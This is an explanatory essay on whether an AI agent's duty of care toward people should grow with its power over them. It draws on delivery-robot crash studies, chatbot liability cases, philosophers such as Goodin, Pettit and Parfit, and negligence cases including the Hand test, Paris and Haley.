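# Should an AI agent's duty of care scale with its power over those nearby?

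## What would it mean for an agent's duty of care to grow with its power?

An AI agent is an AI system that takes physical or digital actions with little step-by-step human direction. Some agents steer machines along streets, while others buy goods, answer customers or write software. Their actions affect people who never chose to deal with them, and an agent may be heavier, faster or better informed than those people. A duty of care is an obligation to take precautions against foreseeable harm to others. The scaling claim is that an agent owes more care the more power it has over the affected party. Power here means what the agent can do to that party's safety, resources or options, including by knowing more than they do. People who accept the claim can mean quite different things by it, and someone can accept one version while rejecting the rest.

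### Two cases

A delivery robot carries a meal along a narrow pavement as a fit adult, a small child and a blind pedestrian with a white cane come the other way. Robots of this kind generally weigh up to 45 kg, according to the Canadian magazine Policy Options. *Delivery robots taking over UK pavements* (2026), from the walking charity Living Streets, reports that they can reach 4 mph in Britain.

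The same collision would injure an adult and a child differently. Paez-Granados and Billard (2022), in *Crash test-based assessment of injury risks for adults and children*, drove a wheeled robot into two dummies, one the size of a child of three to five (1 m tall, 15 kg) and one the size of an average man (81.5 kg). Their top speed, 3.1 metres a second, represented a collision between a robot near the usual speed limit and a person on foot. At that speed, a 60 kg robot hitting the child's chest had an estimated 32% risk of causing serious injury, rising to 51% when the robot was loaded to 133 kg. The adult's main risk was a broken shin, a moderate injury, at 33%. Risk also varies among adults, and the researchers put fracture risk at 1.68 times the baseline for men over 70 and 1.89 times for women over 70.

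The blind pedestrian may be as sturdy as the fit adult, but she lacks warning. Living Streets, which wants the robots off pavements, argues that a white cane or a guide dog does not reliably detect them. The manufacturer Starship concedes in *Accessibility and Robot Delivery* (2026) that its robots, though they avoid people and obstacles in general, cannot yet recognise a cane well enough to announce themselves to the person holding it. When a robot detects a wheelchair, however, it moves more cautiously and a human operator gives it extra attention. Starship's robots therefore already have a more careful mode for wheelchair users, but not yet for blind pedestrians.

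A person's vulnerability depends on how likely an act is to harm them, how severe the harm would be, and how little they can do to avoid it or recover from it. The child would be hurt more severely, and the blind pedestrian would find the harm harder to avoid.

The other case is hypothetical. A retail chain instructs a purchasing agent to buy 500 bowls as cheaply as it can. The seller is a potter who works alone and answers messages in the evening. The agent has records of thousands of earlier purchases and can bargain with forty other potters at the same time. From her messages it correctly infers that she needs cash before the end of the month. The chain is the agent's principal, the organisation it acts for, and the potter is a third party, meaning anyone affected who is not the principal. Her case is in one respect harder than the child's, because the chain has a legitimate interest in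 a low price, while nobody has a legitimate interest in hitting a child.

The closest real dispute is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian small-claims decision by the Civil Resolution Tribunal. A man whose grandmother had died asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot suggested that he could apply for the reduction after booking, which the airline's rules did not allow. The tribunal held that Air Canada owed him a duty of care and had not taken reasonable care to keep its chatbot accurate, and it ordered the airline to pay $812.02. Nobody bargained in that case, so it is no precedent for the potter, but it shows that an agent can harm someone through information alone.

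### Duty, standard and liability

The standard of care is how much precaution the duty requires in given circumstances. The robot's operator owes a duty to both the adult and the child, so if anything grows with power, it will usually be the standard rather than the duty itself.

Negligence is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), from the think tank Interface, explains that courts compare the defendant with a reasonably prudent person in similar circumstances and consider whether that person could have foreseen the type of harm that occurred. The injured party normally has to prove the failure. Strict liability removes that burden because the defendant pays even if it took reasonable care. Courts usually reserve it for abnormally dangerous activities.

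A pending American lawsuit illustrates the difference between negligence and strict liability. Trudy Perez was 73 and working as a parking attendant at Arizona State University when, she alleges, a Starship robot crossed in front of her, then reversed into her as she walked behind it and knocked her down. She suffered a spinal fracture, according to KYMA's *Arizona woman sues food delivery robot company for injuries* (2026). Her suit alleges that the company failed to operate the robot safely. To win on negligence, she has to show that the company failed to take a precaution a careful operator would have taken, perhaps checking behind the robot before it reversed. Under strict liability, she would only have to prove that the robot caused the fracture.

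### Four versions of the scaling claim

The least controversial is the *precaution version*, which holds that an agent should take more precaution around weaker parties because the expected harm to them, the probability of an injury multiplied by its severity, is greater. Paez-Granados and Billard found no significant risk of serious chest injury to the child dummy at 1.5 metres a second, and their modelling suggested that limiting speed around vulnerable people was the most effective protection. A robot that slows for children on these grounds weighs everyone's injuries equally and slows because the expected harm to children is greater.

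The *priority version* also gives extra weight to harm to the weak, even when expected harm is equal. Suppose the robot's brakes fail and it must pass close to somebody. If it passes on the left, there is a 2% chance of injuring the adult, who would need ten days to recover. If it passes on the right, there is a 1% chance of injuring the child, who would need twenty. Expected harm is 0.2 days of recovery either way, so the precaution version gives no reason to prefer either side. If harm to the child counts one and a half times as much, the weighted harm is 0.3 on the right and 0.2 on the left, so the robot should go left.

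Much of the intuitive support for the priority version may actually support the precaution version. A wholesaler would barely notice losing £200, but for the potter it might be a month's clay. If we measure harm in money, their losses are equal, so the potter seems to need extra weight. But if we measure harm by its effect on a life, her loss is already larger and she needs no extra weight to protect her. The two versions differ only once harm is measured properly in this way, so an argument for the priority version has to show that harm to the potter deserves extra weight even after its full effect on her life has been counted.

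Under the *payment version*, power changes who pays for an accident, but not necessarily how anyone behaves. A company could run its robots exactly as before and simply owe compensation to everyone they hurt, whether or not it had been careful. Interface's proposal is similar, but it ties liability to autonomy instead of power. It sorts AI agents into five levels of autonomy and moves liability from user to developer as the level rises, on the model of British law for self-driving vehicles. Autonomy measures how little control the user has over the agent, which can be a poor guide to the agent's power over the person it harms. A heavy machine under remote control, for example, has far more power over people nearby than an agent that sorts holiday photographs unsupervised, even though it has less autonomy.

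The last version, the *assistance version*, is a positive duty to protect or help. *Your delivery robot will now offer the blind real-time, on-the-ground eyes* (Gioino, 2026) describes a working example, in which delivery robots from the company Coco share what they record about obstacles with BlindSquare, an app for blind pedestrians. A robot that didn't share this information would not have injured a pedestrian who later tripped. Under the assistance version, it would still have failed in its duty, because it had detected a hazard that the pedestrian could not see. Common law generally doesn't require strangers to rescue each other, so this version goes furthest beyond existing liability. Helping is also a much smaller burden in the robot's case than in the purchasing agent's, because sharing a map of obstacles takes little from anyone, while telling the potter she had underpriced her bowls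 would cost the agent's principal money.

### Kinds of power, and over whom

Physical force is the most obvious kind of power, but even that is hard to measure. In Paez-Granados and Billard's simulations of head impacts, a robot's mass made little difference above 20 kg, while its speed and the stiffness of its shell mattered a great deal. A rubber cover cut peak acceleration by up to 82%. Doubling a robot's weight therefore does not necessarily double its power to injure a child's head, and an engineer who scaled care to weight alone would neglect speed and stiffness.

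The purchasing agent's power comes mainly from knowledge. It knows what other potters charge and has guessed that this one has a cash problem, while she knows almost nothing about its limits or instructions. An agent can also have power by controlling another's options, which requires neither contact nor deceit. *Robots Among Us*, a study of pavement robots and the people around them, reports that pedestrians stepped around the machines or changed direction to avoid them. That is a small nuisance for most people, but Living Streets points to the wheelchair user who meets a robot where neither can pass and no dropped kerb is near. A participant in *I was Confused by It; It was Confused by Me* (2022), a study of people with visual impairments around robots, complained that pavements had no room for a robot alongside people with canes and guide dogs. If the potter sells most of her work to this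 one chain, its agent has similar control over her options, because its refusal to buy would close off her best one.

An agent can be strong in one of these ways and weak in another. In Tallinn in October 2026, a delivery robot entered a crossing against a red light, and a bus driver braked hard to avoid it. Standing passengers fell and up to nine people were hurt, according to Daily Baltic's *Delivery robot collision injures up to nine bus passengers* (2026). The robot was much weaker than the bus, but it caused harm because the driver did not want to hit it. A few months earlier, somebody in Philadelphia kicked over an Uber Eats robot, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. A machine that could break a child's ribs could not defend itself against an adult's kick.

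The purchasing agent's power also has limits. It cannot see the potter's workshop, it may not know what her bowls cost to make, and a shrewder seller could lie to it about rival offers. Its thousands of records would give it little leverage over the sole manufacturer of a part the chain cannot do without. A single score for the agent's power would be wrong in most of these encounters. The scaling claim makes sense only for a particular agent, party and way of doing harm.

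We also have to choose who counts as a party. Users have at least chosen the agent, and can often adjust it. Counterparties such as the potter agreed to deal with the agent, but it bargains against them. Bystanders agreed to nothing, and on a pavement they are the majority. Burk Chun, a co-founder of the robot maker Serve Robotics, told Fortune (2025) that more people will walk beside a robot than will ever receive a delivery from one. Animals may be affected too. When Guide Dogs UK tested Starship's robots with its dogs, the dogs ignored them, but Living Streets mentions reports of robots crashing into pets. The potter might also send her own AI agent to bargain. Harm to that agent would matter at least because it would harm her. Whether it could also matter for the agent's own sake is a separate and much more contested question.

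### Who bears the duty

"Duty" has two senses when applied to a machine. For the agent, it is a standard of design and conduct, such as slowing down near children or not misstating the terms. For the people who build or deploy the agent, it is a legal obligation that courts enforce against them. The Florida Statutes' *Personal delivery devices and mobile carriers* (2025) includes both. It gives a robot on the pavement the rights and duties of a pedestrian, except that the robot must give way to pedestrians and must not unreasonably interfere with them. It also requires a human operator to control or monitor the robot, and its owner-operator to carry at least $100,000 of liability insurance.

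Air Canada argued, in effect, that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and the tribunal rejected the argument. California has since barred that defence by statute. The enacted text, in AGORA's copy of *California AB 316* (2025), prevents anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from pleading that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Defendants may still contest causation and foreseeability or argue that someone else was at fault. The change may be modest in practice, since the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, *Artificial intelligence* (2025), found no defendant who had ever succeeded with the argument.

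English law reaches much the same result without a special statute. An expert statement from the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce starts from the premise that an AI system has no legal personality and so cannot be legally responsible, the law firm Pinsent Masons reports. Matthew Lavy, who led the drafting, said in remarks reported by the Law Gazette that in real cases somebody has decided to deploy the AI. *UKJT consultation*, a summary of the draft by the law firm CMS, adds that liability will arise under a contract where one exists and otherwise mainly in negligence. On that view, the injured child's family would sue the robot's operator in negligence, while the potter would have to look first at her contract with the chain.

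The design standard can differ from the legal one. Burk Chun's rule for engineers is that "Robots don't have rights to be on sidewalks, people do", which is stricter than Florida's statute. Britain has no statutory definition of a delivery robot, according to Living Streets, yet Starship's robots there take extra care around wheelchairs. The design standard can also be lower than the legal one, if a company finds it cheaper to pay for injuries than to slow its fleet.

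*Acting with AI* (2026) proposes tying the two standards together. Under its "Reasonable Agent Standard", a developer would meet its legal duty by building specified features into the agent, including gates that verify constraints and logs that can show when the agent drifted from its instructions. The proposal responds in part to an agent that allegedly committed its user to large sponsorship payments. These features primarily protect the principal and would help the potter only by luck. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes a different problem. As professions adopt automated tools, the standard of care moves toward what the tools can do, but the duty stays with a human who can oversee only a limited amount of work.

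Lawmakers could one day put the legal duty on the agent itself. The Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, has raised legal personality for AI as a "perhaps radical" option without recommending it, according to Legal Futures' *Law Commission raises “radical” option of granting AI legal personality*. Legal personality would not settle whether an AI can have moral duties. Companies have it too, and philosophers still argue over whether a company can have moral duties beyond those of its members. Whether an AI can have moral duties probably depends on whether it can understand a reason and act on it, which remains in dispute. Engineers can write a rule that slows a robot near children without resolving that dispute.

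## Why might greater power bring stricter duties?

Philosophers have defended a link between power and duty for decades, mostly with parents, welfare states and industrial societies in mind. Several start from the claim that we can owe special care to people we have promised nothing and who can do nothing for us in return. Parents plainly owe a newborn a great deal, for example, though no one has promised it anything and it has nothing to offer. Philosophers disagree about where such duties come from, and their answers support different versions of the claim that duty scales with power.

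### Goodin and Kittay: duties to the vulnerable

Robert Goodin, a political philosopher, begins with duties that nearly everyone accepts. The traditional explanation is that we took them on voluntarily. Goodin (1985), in *Vulnerabilities and Responsibilities*, argues instead that they come from the other person's vulnerability. His case, which he develops at book length in *Protecting the Vulnerable* (1985), runs roughly as follows:

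1. We have special responsibilities to family, friends, clients and compatriots.
2. We never chose many of these relationships, so voluntary commitment cannot be the source of all the responsibilities.
3. In each relationship, one person's interests are especially vulnerable to what the other does.
4. Many strangers are vulnerable to our choices in the same way.
5. We therefore have responsibilities of the same kind to those strangers, and the more vulnerable they are to us, the greater our responsibilities.

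Power matters in Goodin's argument because he holds that a person is always vulnerable to a particular threat and to a particular agent. *The Vulnerability Principle*, a post on a philosophy blog, quotes his remark that the duty depends on the other person's need and also on "your special ability to help". In the post's example, a passenger stops breathing on a flight. Everyone aboard has some duty to the passenger, but a nurse has a stronger one than a philosopher who has never learned resuscitation.

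Goodin counts harm through neglect as well as through action, so his argument supports both the precaution version and the assistance version. As Mackenzie, Rogers and Dodds (2013) explain in *Vulnerability*, a collection of essays, he also sees a particular danger of exploitation when the stronger party has discretionary control over something the weaker party needs and cannot get elsewhere. A potter who sells nearly everything to one chain is the weaker party in such a relationship.

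The step from families to strangers is the most disputed, and Jeffrey Obler attacked it in an exchange with Goodin, *Defending the Welfare State* (1986). Suppose a father sees his own child and another child drowning at equal distances. Both seem equally vulnerable to his choice, but most people would say he owes more to his own. If so, part of his duty comes from something besides vulnerability. The scaling claim is compatible with this example because it requires only that vulnerability be one source of duty. Goodin's larger claim, that vulnerability explains all our special responsibilities, is harder to defend.

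*依靠與平等* (2019), a Chinese-language study of Eva Feder Kittay's book *Love's Labor*, explains that she brought Goodin's idea into feminist philosophy. Kittay criticizes the theory that justice consists of terms which free and equal citizens would accept for their mutual advantage. Everyone depends on other people's care in infancy, many do again in old age, and some do all their lives. Dependents often cannot repay that care, so nobody would owe it to them if duties came only from fair exchange. Kittay concludes that dependency must itself be a source of duties. In *The ethics of care* (2020), she calls the ideal of independence "a mere fiction", for disabled people and for everyone else.

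Kittay's argument supports the assistance version, but for fewer relationships than Goodin's does. In the *Vulnerability* collection, Susan Dodds defines dependence as vulnerability that requires the support of a specific person. An infant depends on its parents in this way. A pedestrian is vulnerable to a cyclist who passes in two seconds, but does not depend on the cyclist for care. Kittay therefore gives strong reasons for carers to help the people in their charge, but much weaker reasons for strangers to help each other.

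### Sen and Jonas: duties of the powerful

The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen argues in *The Idea of Justice* (2009) that someone who is free to take an action, and judges that it would make the world more just, has reason to seriously consider taking it, whether or not anyone could repay her. Sen credits this line of thought to the Buddha, who argued that people have responsibilities to animals because people are so much more powerful. The Buddha compared this to a mother's responsibility for her child. On this argument, she should help because she can make a huge difference to the child's life by doing things it cannot do for itself, not because she gave birth to it or hopes for a reward.

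Sen's argument supports only a weak form of the assistance version. He says that his reasoning is "not a demand for full compliance", since many actions may meet both conditions and nobody can perform them all. More power gives a person more actions to consider without making each duty stricter. A billionaire has reason to consider far more ways of helping than a bus driver does, but Sen's argument doesn't show that the billionaire must drive past a school more carefully than the driver.

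The philosopher Hans Jonas comes closest to the general claim that duties grow with power. He thought earlier moral philosophers had assumed that human action had a short reach, and that ecological damage showed this was no longer true. He argued that people are responsible for whatever their actions can gravely damage. Since modern technology has brought the whole biosphere within their reach, they must answer for it, as Jonas (1980) put it in *Technology and Responsibility*, "because of our power over it". Moser, in *Verantwortung im Spannungsfeld zwischen Machtentfaltung und Verletzlichkeit*, describes this as a reversal of older theories, in which subjects had to justify themselves to God or a sovereign. Jonas instead makes the powerful justify themselves to the fragile, and the more power they have, the more responsibility they bear.

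Readers have drawn from Jonas's *Technology and Responsibility* a duty to seek knowledge that matches the causal power of our actions. A factory owner who discharges a new chemical into a river should first find out what it does to the fish. Jonas therefore supports the precaution version and extends it to the investigation that should come before an act. But he does not show that equal harms matter more when they fall on the weak. Someone carrying a loaded rifle should take more care than someone carrying an umbrella, and the greater harm a rifle can do is enough to explain why. Legal scholars have further examined whether it also matters that a risk is non-reciprocal, meaning that one party exposes the other to most of the danger.

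### Pettit: power that nobody uses

Goodin, Sen and Jonas are all concerned with harm that someone might do or prevent. Philip Pettit, an Irish political philosopher, argues that unchecked power can wrong a person even if its holder never uses it. One of his examples is Nora, the wife in Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*. Her husband Torvald lets her do nearly everything she wants, but law and custom would allow him to stop her whenever he chose. Pettit's argument is roughly this:

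1. A free person of equal standing does not live at someone else's mercy.
2. Anyone over whom another person holds unchecked power lives at that person's mercy, even while he leaves her alone.
3. Such power therefore wrongs her, whether or not he ever uses it.

Pettit calls this condition domination. *Rawls and Non-Domination* explains the second premise by comparison with slavery, since a slave with a kind master is still a slave. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers disagree about whether domination consists in having a certain kind of power or in exercising it.

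Pettit counts only unchecked power as domination, which is his answer to the worry that people everywhere hold power over others that they don't use. Any adult on a station platform could push a stranger onto the track, but the law forbids it and the police would arrest anyone who did it, so the stranger does not depend on goodwill alone. Domination also comes in degrees, and a weak check leaves more of it than a strong one.

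Self-restraint does not count as a check. Even if Torvald sincerely resolved never to interfere, Nora would still depend on his keeping that resolution. Pettit's argument therefore fits none of the four versions of the scaling claim. A buyer who always treats the potter gently satisfies the precaution version, but he still dominates her if she has no other customer and no means of redress. A contract she could enforce or a second customer would help her. In terms of the two senses of duty distinguished earlier, Pettit gives reasons for a legal duty on power-holders to accept outside control, but much less reason to settle for a standard of conduct that they set for themselves.

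### Does extra weight count vulnerability twice?

The priority version holds only if an equal harm matters more when it falls on a weaker person, which nobody has yet shown. According to the double-counting objection, it doesn't matter more, because the facts that make a person vulnerable already raise the expected harm to her. Multiplying a properly calculated expected harm by a further factor for vulnerability counts those facts twice.

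*The Vulnerability Principle* describes a runaway trolley that can take one of two tracks. Five people who can step aside are standing on one track, and one person lies unconscious on the other. The post recommends sending the trolley toward the five because the unconscious person is specially vulnerable. Suppose each of the five has a 2% chance of failing to move. The expected number of deaths is then 0.1 on their track and about 1 on the other. The unconscious person's vulnerability decides the case only by raising the expected harm, so it needs no extra weight.

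Mackenzie and colleagues distinguish two views of vulnerability. Some philosophers think it is itself a source of obligation, while others think it is a sign of obligations whose real source is harm or need. Mackenzie and colleagues find the second view more plausible, though they don't argue for it there. Goodin says that vulnerability is a source, but he derives the duty to protect the vulnerable from a general duty to promote people's interests, and that general duty doesn't give a weak person's interests more weight. He adds that his principle is above all an argument for helping people in dire need. He may mean that these people take priority, or only that helping them does the most good.

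The best reply to the objection comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit. *Equality and Priority* (1997) defines the Priority View as the claim that "Benefiting people matters more the worse off these people are." Parfit avoids double counting by using units that each represent a roughly equal benefit to whoever receives them, so a rise from 9 to 10 benefits a person as much as a rise from 99 to 100. If £200 means more to the potter than to a wholesaler, the units already include that difference. The extra weight depends separately on how badly off she is.

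Parfit borrows an example from the philosopher Thomas Nagel, who imagines having one healthy, happy child and one with a painful disability. The family can move to a city, where the disabled child could get special treatment, or to a suburb, where the healthy child would flourish. Parfit puts figures on the choice, with the warning that they suggest more precision than is possible:

| | Healthy child | Disabled child | Total |
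|---|---|---|---|
| City | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Suburb | 25 | 9 | 34 |

A utilitarian, who adds up benefits without weighting them, chooses the suburb, because the healthy child gains five units there while the disabled child loses one. A prioritarian might choose the city, but only if she gives the worse-off child much more weight. Parfit sets no exact weights. If a unit counts twice as much for someone half as well off, the suburb is still better. If it counts four times as much, the city is slightly better.

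In another of Parfit's examples, neither half of humanity knows the other exists. Either half the people have a well-being of 100 and half have 200, or everyone has 145. Utilitarians prefer the unequal world because its average is higher, at 150. Doubling the weight for people half as well off is enough to make the equal world better, although the same weighting favoured the suburb for Nagel's family. People who accept the Priority View can therefore still disagree about a case, and any formula that favours the least powerful would need to specify how steeply the weights rise.

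Giving extra weight to a badly off person's losses only broke a tie in the case of the robot whose brakes had failed, but it can also reverse a choice between risks. Suppose a driver must impose either a 3% risk of a ten-unit loss on a well-off person or a 2% risk of the same loss on a badly off person. The expected losses are 0.3 and 0.2 units, so under the precaution version, the driver should put the badly off person at risk. If that person's losses count double, the weighted figures become 0.3 and 0.4, so under the priority version, the driver should put the well-off person at risk instead.

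Parfit's reply defends extra weight against the charge of double counting, but it bases that weight on how badly off someone is, which is not the same as how weak they are. He compares the worse off to people at high altitude, who would find it just as hard to breathe if nobody lived below them. Likewise, the extra weight depends on a person's absolute level of well-being, not on her relation to anyone stronger. A rich, contented man who cannot swim is entirely in a lifeguard's power, yet the Priority View gives him no extra weight for that. A desperate mugger has power over his victim, yet his losses may count for more than hers. A healthy, happy child in front of a heavy machine gets extra weight only if she is badly off in some other way or the injury would leave her badly off.

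Michael Otsuka and Alex Voorhoeve have raised a further difficulty about cases where only one person is at risk. Suppose she is at level 20, and somebody must choose for her between a certain fall to 15 and an even chance of staying at 20 or falling to 11. The gamble gives her a higher expected level, 15.5, and she might well prefer it. A prioritarian who doubles the weight at half the level would choose the certain fall, even though nobody else's interests call for her to give anything up. Parfit (2012) replied in *Another defence of the priority view*, where he discussed how cases that affect one person differ from cases that affect several, and whether the weights belong to actual or expected benefits. The case for extra weight is therefore weaker for a single pedestrian on an empty street than when two people's interests conflict.

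### Equal status and self-inflicted exposure

People can have equal moral status without being owed identical treatment, so it isn't necessarily wrong to take more care with some than with others. The philosopher Richard Arneson (2014) distinguishes the claim that people have equal dignity and worth from the claims that equal outcomes are valuable and that the worse off should have priority. Paul Formosa, a contributor to *Vulnerability*, argues from Kant's ethics that we owe vulnerable people the same duties as everyone else, but that fulfilling those duties can take more effort. A doctor running a drug trial owes every volunteer an honest explanation of the risks, and may need an hour to give it to someone who finds it hard to follow.

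Formosa's answer defends the precaution version well. The priority version is more vulnerable to the objection, because it explicitly counts a well-off man's broken leg as a smaller moral loss than an equally bad break for someone worse off. A prioritarian can reply that the weight depends on how well off someone is, not on who they are, so the two people's weights would switch if their positions did.

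Some people are weak because of their own choices, such as a man who gets drunk and lies down in the road, or a potter who turns away a second customer and ends up dependent on the first. In a book-length debate with David Schmidtz about personal responsibility, which Shapiro (1999) reviewed in *Welfare Cases*, Goodin defended the welfare state as an efficient way to make responsibility collective. His earlier work described duties as often being "things that just happen to you". For example, a driver who comes across the drunk man has to brake even though she did nothing to put him there.

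The man's own fault matters more to who should pay if she hits him. None of the five philosophers' arguments directly supports the payment version, because each concerns how the powerful should act or what limits their power. Fault may also reduce any extra weight. Rendall interprets the Priority View as a kind of utilitarianism adjusted for desert, assuming that nobody has any other claims. On that reading, a person who deserved to be badly off might lose the extra weight. But being careless about a risk is very different from deserving to suffer, and Parfit deliberately left desert out of his examples.

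### How much can the duty ask?

A duty that grows with power might grow without limit. The precaution version has a stopping point, since a precaution is not worth taking once its burden exceeds the harm it prevents. The assistance version allows a much longer series of demands. If a donor can save a stranger from losing ten units by giving up one of her own, the gain outweighs the loss. The same is true for the next stranger, and the one after that, until she has so little left that each further gift hurts her as much as it helps the recipient. Goodin's theory makes this problem worse, because he denies that strangers should get only what is left after we have looked after family and friends.

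Sen avoids the problem by asking only that people consider helping. This may ask too little, because someone could sincerely consider each case, decline every time and still meet the obligation. Goodin (1988) has a more practical answer in *What is so special about our fellow countrymen?*, which treats special responsibilities as a way of assigning general duties to particular agents. If a crowded beach has a lifeguard, not every swimmer needs to watch every child. The others can swim, and shout for the lifeguard when they see someone in trouble. If nobody is assigned the duty, or the assigned agent fails, the general duty remains, which is why Goodin thinks states must help refugees whom no other state protects.

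Kittay adds that the helper's welfare matters too, because people who care for dependents often give up income and independence and so become vulnerable themselves. She proposes a principle called *doulia*, under which society supports carers so that they can support others. *Private Dependence, Public Personhood* (2014) raises the objection that her approach creates two tiers of justice, because it leaves the care relationship itself in a private sphere outside politics. Even so, her principle improves on a duty that exhausts whoever is nearest.

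Agents can share the burden only when several of them can help. If one doctor on an island has the only supply of a drug, nobody else can share the duty. The demandingness objection is therefore strongest where power is most concentrated, which is also where the scaling claim implies the greatest duties. An advocate of the assistance version needs some limit on how much the helper must sacrifice, and none of the five arguments supplies a figure.

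### Protection as control

Protection can also leave people worse off. Mackenzie and colleagues criticise Goodin for focusing on protection and giving too little attention to people's ability to run their own lives. Their term "pathogenic vulnerability" covers, among other things, new vulnerabilities that attempts to help can create. For example, a person with a cognitive disability depends on carers, who may abuse her. Wendy Rogers, one of the editors, gives an example from medical research. Ethics rules often protect vulnerable groups by requiring informed consent and excluding people who cannot give it from studies. Doctors may then know less about how to treat the people the rules were meant to protect.

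Mackenzie and colleagues reply that protection should aim to restore people's control over their lives wherever possible. A buyer who guesses that the potter is short of cash could refuse to deal with her because she might accept a bad price, but then she would lose the sale. Telling her what similar bowls usually sell for would protect her better, because she could then decide for herself.

Pettit's argument makes the danger of paternalism more serious. A protector who takes over someone's decisions gains power over her, however kind he is. On the scaling claim, he then owes her still more care, and if he provides it by taking over more decisions, his power grows again. Reducing the power instead avoids this cycle. Moellendorf (2020) notes that a person becomes less vulnerable when somebody weakens the factors that threaten her. A town worried about fast traffic could keep its children indoors,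 but slowing the cars would protect the children without giving anyone more control over them.

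## Does negligence law already demand more care toward the vulnerable?

Courts in Britain and the United States require more precaution where a weaker person might be harmed, mostly without a special rule for the weak. They apply one standard, reasonable care in the circumstances, and treat the other person's weakness as one of the circumstances. Jacobus tenBroek (1966), in *The Right to Live in the World*, dates the first such English ruling to 1831, when a court held that everyone, "paralytic as well as others", had a right to walk in the road and to reasonable care from carriage drivers. TenBroek, a blind legal scholar, thought the courts had applied the principle grudgingly.

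### The Hand test

The best-known account of how much care is reasonable comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), a dispute over a sunken barge. In January 1944, a tug's crew in New York harbor cast off a line between two rows of moored barges, and six barges broke adrift. One of them, the *Anna C*, struck a tanker, whose propeller made a hole in the barge. Nearby tugs had pumps that could have kept it afloat, but its attendant had gone ashore the evening before and nobody was aboard to notice the leak, so it sank with its cargo of flour. The Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, had to decide whether the barge's owner had also been careless.

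Judge Learned Hand wrote that the owner's duty depended on the probability that the barge would break away (P), the gravity of the injury if she did (L), and the burden of adequate precautions (B). Someone who omits a precaution is negligent if

B < P × L

Hand applied his formula without figures, reasoning that in a crowded wartime harbor, where tugs were constantly moving barges, the owner should have kept someone aboard during daylight working hours. The owner therefore bore a third of the loss from the sinking. Hand's idea of a burden included more than money, since he added that the barge "must not be the bargee's prison".

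The delivery robot shows how the formula treats weaker people. Suppose that slowing down for a passer-by costs the operator 5 pence in lost time and removes the risk of a collision. The other figures are equally illustrative:

| | Chance of injury (P) | Size of injury (L) | Expected harm (P × L) | Cost of slowing (B) | Must the robot slow? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fit adult | 1 in 100,000 | £2,000 | £0.02 | £0.05 | No |
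| Frail pedestrian | 1 in 50,000 | £50,000 | £1.00 | £0.05 | Yes |

The frail pedestrian is twice as likely as the other pedestrian to get hurt, because she cannot step aside as quickly, and her injury would be 25 times as bad. The operator owes both the same standard of care, but that standard requires the operator to slow the robot only for her.

The robot's power affects the result in the same way. If a faster model raised the expected harm to the fit adult from 2 pence to 6, it would have to slow for him as well. Ability can also reduce the burden. A robot that can recognise a frail pedestrian with its existing cameras can slow for her alone, which costs far less than slowing for everyone.

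The Hand test gives no extra weight to a weak person's injury once the size of that injury is known, so it supports the precaution version of the scaling claim but not the priority version.

### A mechanic with one eye

Edward Paris, a garage hand for a London borough council, had been practically blind in his left eye since 1941. The council's doctor examined him in 1946. In May 1947, he was hitting a bolt under a raised vehicle with a steel hammer when a piece of metal flew into his good eye and blinded him. The council had not given him goggles.

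Paris was no more likely to be hit by flying metal than a two-eyed mechanic, and goggles would have cost the same for either man. But he had more to lose, since a splinter that would have left a colleague with one eye would leave him with none. The Court of Appeal thought this difference irrelevant, holding that an employer must consider whether a worker is more likely to be injured, but not whether the injury would be more serious.

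In *Paris v Stepney Borough Council* (1950), the House of Lords reversed that decision by a majority and found the council negligent. Even Lord Simonds, who dissented, agreed that an employer owes a duty to each employee individually and must consider how badly an accident would hurt him. He would still have rejected the claim because he thought the trial judge had not properly considered how serious the risk was. A council officer had testified that in 37 years of visiting repair shops, he had never seen a mechanic wear goggles for such work.

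Common practice is evidence of what is reasonable, but courts can find a whole trade careless. Hand's opinion cites an 1843 case in which a schooner broke loose in a gale and ran down another ship. The court held the schooner's owners liable for leaving nobody aboard, even though that was the custom in that harbor. A robot company could point out that none of its competitors' robots slow down for people with white canes, but a court could still find it negligent.

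### A blind man and a trench

The council knew about Paris's eye, but the London Electricity Board knew nothing about John Haley, a blind man who walked alone to his bus each morning with a white cane. Its workers had dug a trench in the pavement and laid a punner, a long-handled tool for ramming earth, at a slant across the path. This was enough to warn anyone who could see it. Haley's cane missed the handle, and he tripped over it. The fall left him deaf.

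In *Haley v London Electricity Board* (1964), the Board argued that it owed care only to able-bodied pedestrians unless it had specific notice of someone else, and that any wider duty would be unmanageable, according to Casemine's summary of the case. The House of Lords unanimously rejected the argument. The Lords had figures showing 7,321 registered blind people in the London area and 107,000 in Great Britain, or about one person in 500. Lord Reid added that everyone was used to meeting blind people on city pavements. The Board therefore had to expect that a blind person might walk by, even if it could not have expected Haley in particular.

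In the court below, Lord Denning had feared that barricades strong enough to keep blind people out of trenches would be "too great a tax on the ordinary businesses of life". But the Lords would have accepted a light fence about two feet high, which the Post Office already used, because a cane would touch it. A Scottish court had taken a similar view in 1920, in *M'Kibbin v Glasgow Corporation*. Lord Salvesen said that a city must take note of people with poor sight or hearing who use its streets. But the court also thought that padding the lampposts would be too much to ask, as tenBroek reports.

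### Known and foreseeable weakness

A defendant who knows that a particular person is vulnerable may owe that person an individual precaution, such as a pair of goggles. If the defendant knows only that vulnerable people are likely to come along, it owes a general precaution that will work for whoever arrives and is cheap relative to the number of people it protects.

If the robot cannot tell frail pedestrians from fit ones, it has to slow for everybody once more than about 3% of passers-by are frail, because the average expected harm then exceeds the 5 pence that slowing costs. Suppose instead that one passer-by in 500 is blind and faces an expected harm of £1. A warning sound that protects only blind people is then worth an average of 0.2 pence per encounter, and the operator would have to install it if it cost less than that.

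Starship's robots can detect wheelchairs but not yet white canes. Under the reasoning in *Haley*, the company could not defend itself in Britain simply by saying its robot had not recognised a blind person. A court would more likely ask what inexpensive precaution would have protected blind people in general.

Some weaknesses are too well hidden to trigger either kind of duty. In 1915, a Nebraska court decided that a railway had no reason to know that typhoid fever had impaired the sight, hearing and reasoning of a man crossing its tracks, whom no employee had yet met. An agent that reads a customer's messages may notice far more than a railway guard could, so previously hidden weaknesses can become foreseeable. The company deploying it would then have to take precautions that a less observant human seller would not.

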